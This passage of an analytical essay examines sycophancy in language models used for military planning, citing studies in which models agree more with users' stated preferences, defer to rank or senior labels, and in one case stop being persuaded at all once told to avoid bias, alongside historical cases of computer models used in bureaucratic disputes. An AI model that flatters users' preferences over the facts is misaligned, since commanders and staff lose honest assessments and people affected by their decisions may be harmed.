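Cheng and colleagues tested models of GPT-4o's generation, and developers have since worked to reduce sycophancy. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more prone to "wet blanket" answers that discourage or moralise too much.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) is less reassuring. Parikh tested 106 models, some released as recently as autumn 2026, on 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers. The models could reply only yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in each decision, so that a model's own leaning would cancel out, and then varied how the user asked.

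| What the user adds to "Is this the better choice?" | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Turns it into a statement ending in "right?" | 7 points lower |
| Turns it into a statement ending in "maybe?" | 20 points higher |
| First states "I've settled on" this option | 24 points higher |

When the user added "right?", agreement fell most in the newest models, by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Yet a stated preference raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, including those where "right?" had lowered it most. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" but 48 points more often when the user had "settled on" the option. Parikh concludes that these models respond to the form of the question, since models that discounted the user's wishes would have agreed less often under both wordings.

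Parikh's results also fit the explanation that the effect of a stated preference comes from training. The developers of OLMo 3.1, an open model, publish a version from each stage of its training. The effect rose from 19 to 42 points at the stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

None of these decisions had a correct answer, but facts about roads and fuel can strengthen or weaken the case for a route. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when an apparently reliable source in the prompt contradicts the user, models more often agree with the source. A plans officer may therefore get a less deferential answer by pasting in the logistics section's fuel figures than by supplying only the colonel's opinion.

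A model's sycophancy score does not necessarily hold for every product built on it. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, presented the same quarrels to four models through their public chat sites and through the direct connection that software developers use. The chat sites were generally more sycophantic, but on one measure DeepSeek was much more sycophantic through the direct connection. There it told both parties to the same quarrel that they were not at fault in 82.3% of cases, compared with 43% on its chat site.

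Military users often have a third kind of access. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), eight companies agreed in May 2026 to deploy their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists Thunderforge and other American planning systems that use commercial language models. These systems probably inherit some of the tendency, but their instructions and data differ from those of the public products, so their scores could be better or worse.

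### Does a colonel get a more agreeable answer than a captain?

A model can get information about rank from a user who mentions it, or from setup instructions that give the model a position of its own, such as assistant to the operations officer.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed, but agreed considerably more when the opinion was phrased as "I believe" than as "they believe". If this holds in a headquarters, a colonel who types an opinion into the model will get more agreement than a captain who reports the colonel's opinion, because of the pronoun rather than the difference in rank.

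Other experiments did find deference to authority. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), five models adopted a wrong claim more often when several authorities made it than when one did. Moving the claim from the start of the prompt to the end also raised the rate, by as much as 9.9 points. A prompt that ends with the brigade commander's guidance and the division commander's endorsement of it would combine the two effects. These findings may conflict with the earlier result partly because of how deference is defined. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) treats deference to a source and agreement with a user as separate tendencies. A commander is the user when typing the prompt and a source when a staff officer types it and cites the commander's view.

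The rank a model is assigned also affects how easily it is persuaded. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had models play pairs such as a police captain and a lieutenant, with one trying to change the other's mind. All six models were easier to persuade when the persuader held the higher position, but the differences were small. Juniors persuaded GPT-5 in 15.7% of conversations, and seniors did so in 18.2%.

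Vijjini and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to show no such bias, and the gap almost vanished. But the model then gave way to juniors in 1.6% of conversations and to seniors in 1.8%, so it had largely stopped being persuaded by anyone. That would be a bad trade-off for a staff, because a captain with a good argument about fuel would fail to persuade the model, as would the colonel.

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) found a much larger effect with a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. Two copies rated the mood of film reviews, then saw each other's ratings and could revise their own. The copy labeled "junior trainee" moved toward its partner in 59% of trials, and the one labeled "senior expert and team leader" did so in 24%. The labels mattered less when Barkett paired GPT-4.1 nano with a weaker model, which moved toward its partner in about three-quarters of trials whichever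 label it had.

Film reviews are very different from military orders, and both studies used models that newer ones have surpassed. Vijjini and colleagues also found that larger models deferred less, so the effect may be slight in the best current systems. Still, a headquarters that tells its planning tool to act as a junior staff officer could unintentionally prompt it to defer.

### Warnings from The Hague and Beijing

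Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, applied the idea to armed forces before most of these experiments appeared. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) treats the problem as partly technical, partly operational and partly organisational. The technical part is training that rewards agreement. In operations, a sycophantic model worsens the biases its users already have. In the Asser Institute's example, an officer receives a model's assessment that a target is clear of civilians, when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. Over time, Kwik expects the organisation to trust its tools too much, presumably because a tool that keeps confirming people's judgement seems reliable.

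Kwik proposes two main remedies for sycophancy. Developers can train models to challenge wrong assumptions and penalise them for agreeing with errors. Militaries can teach officers and commanders about the risk and the wording that triggers it. Kwik considers this teaching necessary because changes to the model will never remove sycophancy completely. Kwik also sketches procedures to limit the damage when both remedies fail.

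The argument is theoretical, as Kwik acknowledges by calling it an initial perspective. Later evidence supports the technical part but complicates the advice on wording. An officer who learned to avoid "right?" would have gained little with the newest models, which already resist it, and might have switched to a hesitant "maybe?", which draws more agreement. Because lists of risky phrases will go out of date as models change, teaching officers to leave the commander's preference out of the prompt should stay useful for longer.

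The Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, made a similar case in June 2026, calling AI sycophancy a "severe threat", according to Liu in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. It warned that models could validate predetermined choices by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives, and that the danger extended to command, intelligence and wargaming. This closely resembles the story of the northern route.

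Liu's report mentions no case of this happening to a Chinese staff. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, explains that PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, the top of China's military command, and prints nothing without authorisation. The PLA Daily article is therefore good evidence of what the institution is willing to say publicly, but not of what its officers have experienced.

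China's leader, Xi Jinping, has purged most of his senior commanders, and Lim also warns that frightened officers may pass upward only what Xi wants to hear. Planning tools that draw on their readiness and supply reports would then repeat the falsehoods and make them look precise. Lim searched roughly 57,000 PLA Daily articles and found none that made this connection. Even a model that never flattered its users would produce misleading results, because the falsehoods would already be in the reports.

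### Is a model worse than an obedient major?

Officers told commanders what they wanted to hear long before language models existed. If a colonel remarks that the north looks right, an ambitious major may produce the same slide with or without a language model, in which case the model only saves time. This is a strong objection to Kwik and PLA Daily, because both describe what a sycophantic model might do without comparing it with what staffs already do.

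A model may be worse than the major in this respect. The colonel knows the major and can discount the major's enthusiasm, but people often assume a machine is neutral. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues frequently described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". If several sections put the same preference to the same model, their matching answers would look like corroboration. Models also write polished prose whether or not the content is sound, as the errors in the Fort Polk drafts showed.

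On the other hand, a model doesn't risk a promotion by disagreeing with the colonel. An officer can also ask it again in a new conversation without mentioning the colonel's preference, which isn't possible with a major who has already heard it.

Settling the matter would take an experiment in which staffs plan the same operation after hearing different things about what the commander wants. The effect of the preference would be:

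pull of the preference = share of staffs recommending north when the commander favours north − share recommending north when the commander favours south

Suppose that staffs without AI recommend the north 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, a pull of 40 points. If a model working alone gives 70% and 50%, its pull is 20 points, so the commander's preference affects it less than it affects the staff. But officers who know the commander's wishes also choose the prompts, so staffs that use the model might still give 85% and 30%, a pull of 55 points that a test of the model alone would not reveal.

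The researchers would also have to plant a serious flaw in the favoured route, such as a fuel shortage, and count how many briefings mention it, since a staff can recommend the commander's choice and still report its flaws honestly. They would need to check whether a commander becomes more confident when a briefing credits its conclusion to AI. They should also distinguish a commander who believes the northern route is better from one who only hopes it is. The prompts in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) make this distinction for professors.

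No published study appears to have tested whether AI flatters commanders more than their staffs do, or whether it makes no difference. Parikh's method tests the model working alone, but on cat names and job offers. Cheng and colleagues compared the effects of human and AI labels, but on civilians thinking about quarrels. Drinkall tested models on military decisions in 90 simulated crises, but counted strikes on civilian targets and did not measure agreement with a commander.

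A headquarters could run the easiest part of the experiment on its own tools in an afternoon. An officer would give the model the same planning problem many times, telling it in half of the runs that the commander favours the north and in the other half that the commander favours the south, and check whether the recommendations differ between the two halves.

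## Is machine-generated analysis used to win arguments between staff sections?

In 1981 the organisation theorists Martha Feldman and James March asked why organisations gather so much information that they never use in decisions. Managers would commission a report, ignore it, and then complain that they needed more information. Feldman and March explained this partly as self-protection, since people blame managers more readily for knowing too little than for knowing too much. They also noticed that much of the information in an organisation comes from people who want a particular decision, and that gathering information makes a good impression whether or not anyone uses it. Eight to Late (2012), a management blog, summarises this last point by calling the volume of information a measure of the decision-maker's competence.

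Staff sections can make the same impression on each other. If operations brings a forty-page annex to a meeting and logistics brings a page of notes, operations looks better prepared, even if nobody has read the annex and the notes are right. A slide headed "AI-assisted analysis supports northern route" might keep logistics from objecting as well as reassure the colonel.

Since the 1970s, researchers have documented people in companies and government departments using computer output to win arguments. The evidence on language models in military headquarters is mostly indirect, so the answer depends largely on how well the older cases apply there.

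### The accountants who kept two sets of books

Markus (1980), in *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, reconstructed how Golden Triangle Corporation, a chemical and energy company with sales of more than $3 billion, adopted a new accounting system. Each division had its own accountants, who stored their records however they liked and sent summaries to the corporate accountants, so the divisions could explain an odd figure before anyone outside saw it. The new system, which started in January 1975, put every transaction into one database. The corporate accountants controlled it and could look into any division's affairs whenever they wanted.

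The corporate accountants were delighted. A divisional accountant wrote a memo complaining in 1975 and an angrier one in 1977. For two years, one division kept its old handwritten ledgers alongside the system, which doubled the work, and insisted that the ledgers were right whenever the two disagreed. It stopped when someone took the ledgers away.

The system did work badly at first. It was often down, reports came late, and an accountant might wait a week to learn that an entry had failed. Technicians had fixed most of this by March 1978, but the divisions were still resisting a year later. Markus found a better explanation in the system's history. Howard, the head of corporate accounting, was on bad terms with Spade, the controller of the chemical divisions, and all of Howard's figures came through Spade. Howard's department bought an accounting package that left each division with its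 own database, then spent more than two and a half years modifying it. Nobody from the divisions sat on the design team, and by the end a single corporate database had replaced the divisional ones.

Markus argues that people resist a system when it takes power away from them, and resist harder when an equal gains that power than when a superior does. The version published in 1983, *Power, politics, and MIS implementation*, compares this explanation with two simpler ones, that the users are difficult or that the system is bad, and finds the power explanation more useful to people who install systems. The evidence comes from two companies, and Markus calls it little more than suggestive.

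Suppose a depot's figures show five days of fuel, but the logistics section reports four because two tankers keep breaking down, and it doesn't mention the adjustment. If the operations section can read the depot's figures in a shared system, it will plan on five. The logistics officers have then lost control of the number and the chance to add what they know about the tankers, and they may start keeping a private spreadsheet. The commander cannot easily tell whether they are guarding their influence or correcting a real error. At Golden Triangle, the divisions were probably both guarding their influence and correcting real errors for the first three years.

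### Why rival agencies bought each other's models

In 1977, researchers at a West German national laboratory asked an American team to find out why German ministries hardly used the laboratory's computer models of government policy. The models were as good as the American ones, which agencies in Washington used all the time. From 1978 to 1981, the team, which included Kenneth Kraemer and John King, studied models that forecast the whole economy and models that simulated how a change in welfare rules would affect households. They published the full account in 1987 as a book, *Datawars*.

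According to *Models, Facts, and the Policy Process* (King and Kraemer, 1992), agencies used computer models because they were "effective weapons in ideological, partisan, and bureaucratic warfare", and the models' technical quality explained very little of that use. An earlier article, *Computer-Based Models for Policy Making* (Kraemer and King, 1986), separates this political use from policy use, in which officials run a model to inform a choice. Political use includes running a model to delay a decision, justify one already made, show one side of a question when the model could show both, or look sophisticated.

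The Food and Nutrition Service, which ran the US Food Stamp programme, wanted analysis both to understand the programme and to win arguments about it. Enrolment jumped in 1974 and 1975, and critics in Congress, the media and the White House budget office attacked the programme with figures that the service could not match. The service paid for new surveys and for a Food Stamp module in MATH, a large simulation of American households. It also wanted better figures than its critics had, such as how much money each congressional district would lose under a proposed change. Those figures helped the service understand the programme's effects and gave members of Congress a reason to defend it.

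Kraemer and King saw the same sequence in several policy areas. The agency in charge of a programme acquired a model first, for both practical and political reasons. Its rivals then acquired one mainly to keep up because, as a Labor Department official put it, "some numbers beat no numbers every time". Some rivals engaged in "counter-modeling". In 1976, for example, the House Agriculture Committee built its own simple forecast because conservatives on the committee thought the MATH model had a liberal bias. Others ran the same model as their rival to keep it honest, which the researchers call "accountability modeling". The Congressional Budget Office adopted the health and welfare department's models partly for this purpose.

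Model forecasts did not always win policy arguments. The Treasury's tax model correctly forecast that the Reagan-era tax cuts would reduce revenue, but Congress passed them anyway. Reagan's supporters had their own model, the Claremont model, which economists on both sides soon dismissed as naive. Kraemer and King conclude that a model that proves no better than guesswork eventually loses its political value. But they chose models that had already lasted more than five years, so their cases provide little evidence of how much damage a bad model can do before people recognize its flaws.

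Federal agencies answer to different authorities and can fight for years, whereas a brigade's staff sections answer to one commander, who can end an argument quickly. Such contests should therefore be shorter in a headquarters. The sections still have a motive to fight, because they compete for the same trucks, aircraft and time with the commander.

### McNamara's analysts

The Pentagon had a similar contest in the 1960s. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, relied on systems analysis, which compares ways of reaching a military aim by what each would achieve and what it would cost. The costs included years of running expenses, which officers tended to leave out. *The McNamara Revolution*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, explains that nobody held officers accountable for those expenses.

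The economist Alain Enthoven ran the analysis. Enthoven (1968), in *Oral History Transcript*, recalls that in 1959, when he worked at the research organisation RAND, good studies kept "ending up in the files" without any visible result. He moved to the Pentagon in 1960, and within a year or so he was doing similar work for a Secretary who acted on it.

Charles Hitch, Enthoven's superior, insisted that systems analysis was in no case "a substitute for sound and experienced military judgment". Even so, it changed what counted as a good argument. The services had long made such studies for their own use. According to *Cost/Effectiveness*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article from the period, they now had to submit studies of perhaps four or five alternatives with each request, and they frequently ended up with a system that was not their first choice. Acquisition Talk's *The false efficiency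 of systems analysis* (2021) quotes the scholar Robert Art, who thought the demand for such studies had turned experienced officials into novices. Only McNamara and his small personal staff knew how to do the analysis he required.

The vocabulary made things worse, because a general who had commanded a division in Korea could hardly dispute it in a meeting. The Army history gives the example of a definition of efficiency that begins "the maximization of a quasi-concave ordinal function".

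The Army responded by building its own analysis offices to match those of the Defense Department. It set up one for force planning on 21 February 1966 and one for weapons systems on 20 February 1967. Kraemer and King later found the same competition for parity among civilian agencies. The Army took five or six years to catch up, and by then the Vietnam War had made cost-effectiveness a lower priority for the department, so disputes had largely shifted to other matters.

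Meyers and Wong write in *In Defense of Defense Analysis* that McNamara astutely used the new planning and budgeting system to shift the balance of power from the services to his own office. But an argument can serve somebody's interests and still be correct. According to American Heritage, the Air Force lost its case for the B-70 bomber because the aircraft was terribly expensive and would have been vulnerable in the air and on the ground.

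The analysts also helped some officers against their own superiors. Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of a book that Enthoven co-wrote, recounts that Army officers who proposed moving troops into battle by helicopter got a cool reception from their seniors until McNamara's office encouraged them. Enthoven had an obvious interest in telling that story. In his 1968 interview he said that most people in the Defense Department worked to advance their own project or service, while McNamara's appointees, himself included, worked for the country as a whole. The services presumably saw his office as another section defending its own position.

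### A general abolishes a method

Forty years later, a planning method was overruled by rank. Air Force planners had developed the method, called effects-based operations, from their experience in the 1991 Gulf War. It starts from the result a commander wants, such as an enemy who can no longer coordinate his air defences. Planners then look for the quickest way to achieve that result, which may not involve destroying the enemy's forces. US Joint Forces Command, which developed concepts for all the services, adopted the idea and added two computer-supported techniques, which planners used to model the enemy as a set of connected systems and try to predict how an attack on one part would affect the others.

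In August 2008 Marine General James Mattis, who had led US Joint Forces Command for nine months, ordered it to stop using, sponsoring or exporting the terms and concepts of effects-based operations. In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, he argued that the method assumed planners could predict an enemy who has free will and adapts. He also argued that it created a "counterproductive information appetite" in American headquarters, encouraged micromanagement and confused the officers who had to carry out the orders. He blamed Israel's heavy reliance on such ideas for part of its poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006. He also criticised the method's effect on authority inside the headquarters, describing it as "staff, not command, led".

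Mattis still thought the approach worked for targets such as power grids and railways, whose behaviour planners can calculate, and he kept the analysis of a network's key points as a way to choose targets. He supported his case with studies and examples, but he could settle the matter with a memorandum whether or not the staff were convinced, while Enthoven's opponents had needed a rival analysis.

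The defeated side thought the real dispute was about money. *The Assault on EBO* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) argues that ground officers saw effects-based operations as a threat to their budgets and dominance. It quotes an Army colonel who wrote that many senior Army leaders regarded the concept as a way to enrich the Air Force at the expense of land forces. Mattis had also endorsed a fierce attack on the concept in 2005, before he took over the command. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, so it is hardly neutral, but both camps evidently believed the other's theory of war was also a bid for resources.

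David Deptula, the Air Force general who did most to develop the approach, said that Joint Forces Command had turned it into a checklist of dozens of steps and made it "too prescriptive and over-engineered". Mattis made the same complaint in his list, in almost the same words, but his order discarded both Deptula's original idea and the software-heavy version that neither man liked.

Mattis's victory was limited because he could not dictate doctrine for all the services. The Army War College's journal printed a reply by Tomislav Ruby next to Mattis's guidance, as Small Wars Journal noted at the time, and by January 2013 the Air Force was preparing new doctrine that endorsed an effects-based approach. A commander who distrusts an AI tool could presumably do as Mattis did and immediately stop the staff from using it in arguments. That would protect a headquarters from a bad tool, but banning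 a good one would deprive some sections of their best evidence.

### When a paper takes minutes to write

The models used in these older contests were expensive. The Congressional Budget Office reportedly spent more than $1 million on one company's economic models and services in 1980, and an agency's staff needed about two years of training before they could run MATH by themselves. Kraemer and King noted that not every group in a policy fight could afford to take part. A language model removes most of that barrier. An officer with a GenAI.mil account can ask for a well-organised paper on why the engineers should have the trucks and get it within minutes.

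Checking that paper still takes time. Somebody has to look up the sources, redo the sums and perhaps telephone a battalion to ask how many trucks are running. Take an invented headquarters with four staff sections, each of which submits one paper a day. A proper check takes an hour per paper, and the officers who do the checking have six hours between them. The share they can check is:

share checked = hours available / (sections × papers per section × hours per check)

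If the result is more than 1, they can check everything and have time left over.

| Papers from each section per day | Hours of checking needed | Share the staff can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% |
| 5 | 20 | 30% |

Suppose one paper in ten contains a serious error, and an hour's check always finds it. If each section produces one paper a day, the headquarters catches every error. If each produces five, the headquarters receives an average of two seriously flawed papers a day and misses 1.4 of them, even though the error rate hasn't changed and the checkers work two hours a day longer.

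No section has much reason to limit how many papers it writes. If operations alone goes from one paper a day to five, it supplies five of the day's eight papers, and the checkers can review only six. If logistics still writes one careful paper a day, it supplies just an eighth of the total. A section chief who worries about this will probably start writing more.

AI can also speed up the checking. To get through all twenty papers in six hours, the staff would have to cut each check from an hour to 18 minutes. A model can quickly compare a paper's figures with its cited sources, but that comparison won't show that two tankers broke down this morning. If calls to people who know such things take up half of each check, and AI reduces the other half to nothing, twenty papers still take ten hours and the staff can check only 60% of them in the time available. They can check all twenty in time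 only if the facts are already in a system that the model can read and somebody has kept up to date.

Some organisation theorists now see this gap as generative AI's main effect on organisations. *The Appearance of Knowing* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Management Inquiry*, argues that AI makes it easy to produce the appearance of knowledge, "plausible claims that circulate as if warranted", and disputes the familiar claim that it is making thinking itself nearly effortless. *Beyond the tool view of AI* (2026), in the journal *Strategic Organization*, adds that AI systems produce knowledge claims by a logic quite different from that of professional expertise. An engineer who says that a river bank will hold a tank has usually stood on a similar bank, and colleagues know how to question that kind of claim.

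The first essay is surely right about the kind of papers staffs write, but it seems too gloomy as a general description. Models also produce correct work that nobody in the headquarters could have done in the time available. Commanders have trouble telling the good papers from the bad ones because they look alike. A forty-page annex used to be evidence that somebody had spent days on the problem, but now somebody may only have asked a model for it. Readers who learned their habits before 2023 may take a while to adjust.

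It is harder to say whether staff sections already use such papers against each other. The three captains at Fort Polk describe no quarrel in which one section cited AI output against another, and their staff used AI mostly for drafts that every section needed. The prediction that sections will do so is inferred from the older cases and from the change in how much work a paper takes. A headquarters could test it by keeping a log of disputed papers that records who submitted each one, whether it cited AI, whether anyone checked the facts and which side won. If AI-backed papers win more often only when nobody has checked them, they probably win because of how they look.

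### If both sides have a model

Perhaps none of this matters once every section has the same tools. King and Kraemer go further and argue that models improve a debate if all sides have them. A modeller has to write down what the model includes and leaves out, so opponents can find the assumptions and attack them. A good model is also consistent, so if someone alters it to get a convenient answer, other results usually go wildly wrong, and a rival with a copy will notice. Models are also good at exposing foolish plans. Officials ran the Treasury's tax model nearly 1,500 times in 1980, and politicians of all parties used it to avoid embarrassments such as a tax that would cost more to administer than it raised.

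Only the last of these benefits carries over easily to language models. An operations officer can ask a model to find the worst flaw in the night attack before the logistics captain does, and then fix it quietly. Models offer less consistency, because two sections can ask the same model for opposite conclusions and each get a sensible-looking paper. The assumptions a model lists on request may also be incomplete.

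Sections could recover much of the old discipline by sharing a calculation. If operations and logistics use the same spreadsheet to calculate fuel from distance, load and the number of working tankers, they can argue about the number of tankers. A language model can help either side build or explain the spreadsheet. This is close to King and Kraemer's recommendation of common data, several models that reflect different perspectives, and help for any legitimate position that lacks a model.

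King and Kraemer advise against giving the tools to one neutral analysis cell and letting it settle disputes, as a headquarters might prefer to do. Their evidence is West Germany, where the central bank and the federal statistics office tightly controlled technical analysis and stayed out of political fights, partly for fear of backing the losing side. Models therefore had little influence on policy. Unlike a parliament, a brigade has a commander who can order the staff to use the neutral cell's work, but officers who had no part in that work may treat it as the divisional accountants treated the corporate database.

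The weaker claim, that two models cancel out, overlooks the work of checking what they produce. Suppose operations submits five papers for a night attack and logistics submits five against it, all equally fluent. Checking them would take ten hours, and the attack is tonight. Neither side has gained an advantage, and nobody has yet called the fuel convoy to confirm its location. The commander will probably side with whichever officer has been right before or has the higher rank, as a commander might have done without the papers.

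## Who gains and who loses standing when a new analytic tool arrives?

A commander who lacks time to check competing staff papers relies on the officer with the best record or the highest rank. An analytic tool can slowly change who has the best record. Over a year, it alters who sees the facts first, who has to ask whom for help, and whose judgement colleagues respect. Nobody appears to have followed a military staff through this change, but researchers have studied it in hospitals, a police station, a sales organisation and an investment bank, often by observing employees on site for months. Applying any of their findings to a military headquarters is an untested inference, though some inferences are safer than others.

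### The same scanner in two hospitals

The classic study is Stephen Barley's, published in 1986. He spent about a year in the radiology departments of two American hospitals as they began to use identical CT scanners, which build cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Technologists operate the scanners, and radiologists, who are doctors, interpret the images. *Institution and Action*, a guide to the study from the podcast Talking About Organizations, gives the hospitals' code names as Urban and Suburban and explains that Barley expected the scanners to upset established habits and wanted to see what would replace them.

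At Suburban, the technologists knew the new scanner better than most of the radiologists did. They ended up explaining images to the radiologists, as tactfully as they could. The radiologists found this embarrassing and began to stay away from the scanner room, and the technologists took over many routine decisions. At Urban, the radiologists knew the technique and the technologists were new to it. The radiologists gave orders, reversed the technologists' choices and sometimes took the controls, so the technologists learned to ask before acting. They became more independent later, but less so than those at Suburban.

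The machines were the same, so the difference must have come from the people, and much of it depended on who understood the scanner at the start. A brigade whose captains have used language models for years under a colonel who has not might develop like Suburban. If the operations officer is the expert and the captains are beginners, it might develop like Urban. Suburban's pattern has a drawback for a headquarters, because the doctors there avoided embarrassment by staying away. A colonel who does the same will stop asking how the captain got the numbers. The colonel also has a say in the captain's evaluation and next posting, so the captain has a strong reason to be tactful.

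People in the same profession can also disagree about whether they are gaining or losing standing. *The AI of the Beholder* (Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta, 2024) examines how radiology professionals in England's National Health Service made sense of AI. Front-line staff thought it was encroaching on their work and threatening their control over it. Colleagues in other roles thought it would complement their work or even widen its scope. These perceptions may turn out to be wrong, but they are a reason to ask the intelligence analysts, as well as the officer in charge of innovation, about a new tool.

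### How a police back office got a seat at the table

The most detailed account of people who interpret a machine's output for their superiors is a study of the Dutch police, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021). It reports 31 months of fieldwork at a station in a large Dutch city, from October 2016 to April 2019, with 565 hours of observation and 33 formal interviews. Lauren Waardenburg also published the study with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

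The police had built a program called the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which predicted where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes were likely over the coming week. It divided the country into small squares and coloured the risky ones on a map. The police managers who decided where to send patrols never really looked at the map. One told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." The data scientists who built CAS worked in another building and rarely spoke to the managers.

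An intelligence department of about fifteen people had the job of connecting the two groups. Its "intelligence officers" had less standing than military officers with that title. Until then, they had mostly searched databases on behalf of police officers who lacked access, a back-office job with low status and low educational requirements. The data scientists thought the intelligence officers could explain the predictions to managers without knowing how the model worked. Waardenburg describes how the intelligence officers' role then changed in three stages.

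The officers began as messengers. Each week an officer made 168 selections from a menu of time slots and typed the predictions into a document. The officers were afraid to leave out a prediction that might come true, and they assumed that the managers knew what the predictions were based on. The managers did not, and they found the lists too long to use.

The officers then began interpreting the predictions for the police. They asked the data scientists for a way to see why a square had turned red, and received a list of the model's variables. When one of them pointed out that CAS was predicting break-ins to cars where cars were not allowed, a data scientist replied that it really was a parking area. The officers had more success with the police. They took printed predictions to police officers who knew the neighbourhoods, asked about locks and street lighting, and learned that managers wanted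 as little text as possible. They cut the average list from 28 time slots to five and from 56 locations to two, and added details such as the type of housing or the name of a possible suspect.

They also removed burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before. This probably made the list more believable, but it discarded the predictions most likely to give the managers new information.

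The managers liked the new lists. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, which won the station a national award, and the managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Waardenburg points out that there could have been other reasons for the fall, such as criminals moving into cybercrime. The officers' standing rose anyway. Managers invited them to regular management meetings and gave them about twenty minutes at the start to present their advice.

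In the last stage the officers became what Waardenburg calls curators, by analogy with the art curators who grew from caretakers into trusted experts. They had given up trying to understand CAS, so they asked the local IT desk for their own Excel tool, which sorted past police reports but made no predictions. They used these reports to decide where the problem was, then looked at CAS and counted any agreement as support. Their briefing shrank to one slide with a recommendation and no source. Managers looked at their phones during the presentation and usually followed the recommendation.

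The managers never noticed the change. In one email, they still cited the burglary predictions as the reason for sending a specialised team to an area. The head of the intelligence department had told his staff to keep such choices away from management, who "just need a clear recommendation". Wendy, one of the officers, said managers now saw the department as a partner, with "a seat at the table".

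Patrol officers lost some discretion. One officer, Jay, recalled that a prediction used to be a suggestion that someone drive around an area. Now patrols had to report at the end of a shift that they had been there, even if they had seen nothing.

The study does not establish whether the officers' advice was better than the predictions it replaced, because nobody compared the two. The officers had information that was not in CAS, so their advice may have been better. Waardenburg observed only one station closely, but also attended regional and national meetings, where intelligence officers from other stations came to agree that they needed to substitute their own judgement for the predictions.

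### Could anyone have explained the predictions?

Waardenburg attributes the officers' failure to understand CAS to the opacity of machine learning. But CAS used logistic regression, an old method, and Waardenburg acknowledges that it was a relatively basic system. An ordinary logistic regression adds up weighted facts about each square:

log-odds of a crime = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

The log-odds is a probability written on a different scale, so a higher number means that a crime is more likely. Each x is one of the 47 variables, such as the number of burglaries in the past two weeks or the average house price. Each b is the weight that the program learned for that variable from three years of records. Anyone with the weights can work out how much a variable raises the risk in one square above that in an average square:

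contribution of a variable = its weight × (its value in this square − its average value)

Suppose recent burglaries contribute 1.1 in some square, house prices 0.3 and everything else 0.1. The total of 1.5 makes the odds of a burglary about four and a half times those in an average square, mostly because of the recent burglaries. An intelligence officer called Fred told Waardenburg that knowing the source of a prediction would affect his advice. He would suggest patrols if it came from past crimes, but if it came from the wealth of the area, he would suggest warning residents to improve their locks.

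Wendy had said that even the top three reasons behind each prediction would help. The data scientists could probably have produced such a list. However, any ranking is unreliable when variables rise and fall together, and the variable that contributes most to a prediction may not cause the crimes. The boundary that Waardenburg calls impassable looks partly like an ordinary communication failure between two groups who met about twice a year. This is mildly encouraging for a headquarters, because a commander can order such groups to meet more often.

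Language models are harder to explain, though they seem easier. Nobody can break a model's answer into 47 contributions with a pocket calculator, but a user who asks for reasons will get them in clear prose, whether or not they reflect how the model arrived at the answer. The Dutch officers turned to their own sources because CAS gave them no reasons. A staff officer who has a page of plausible reasons may feel no need to look further and may just pass them on.

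The Dutch managers also relied on one department to bring them the predictions. An American commander can open GenAI.mil without help, and the Pentagon wants people to do so. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes an Uncle Sam-style poster there that reads "I want YOU to use AI". Direct access should make it harder for one section to control what the commander hears, though the commander may still lack the time to use it. Specialised systems such as Maven and Thunderforge may resemble the Dutch case more closely if only a few people in a headquarters know how to use them well.

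If an intelligence section curated the tool's output, the commander might believe there were two assessments in agreement when there was only one. A logistics captain who objected would prepare to challenge the model's recommendation, although the judgement was an intelligence major's. A chief of staff could check for this by keeping the tool's original output with each briefing slide for a month and comparing the two.

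### Pretending to use a tool can entrench it

The Dutch officers gained standing by quietly setting an algorithm aside, but account managers in a sales organisation lost standing after trying to avoid one. *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends, Faraj and Huysman, 2021) describes how the organisation introduced software that made predictions from large datasets. The account managers knew their customers through personal contact and did not want the change, so they pretended to comply and tried to carry on as before.

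Pachidi and colleagues call this show of cooperation symbolic conformity. The technologists who had introduced the algorithm meanwhile presented its good side, which the researchers call symbolic advocacy. The apparent cooperation gave the technologists a success to point to, and their talk of success presumably made it harder for anyone to admit that the cooperation was feigned. The organisation eventually adopted the algorithm in full, and model predictions replaced the personal knowledge that the account managers' expertise had rested on.

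The researchers call the result a change in the "regime of knowing", the shared sense of what is worth knowing, how to find it out and who has the authority to decide such questions. A logistics captain in a headquarters may find out how many tankers are running by phoning the battalions. If the commander starts asking what the dashboard shows, those calls count for less, even though they are as accurate as ever and the captain holds the same post.

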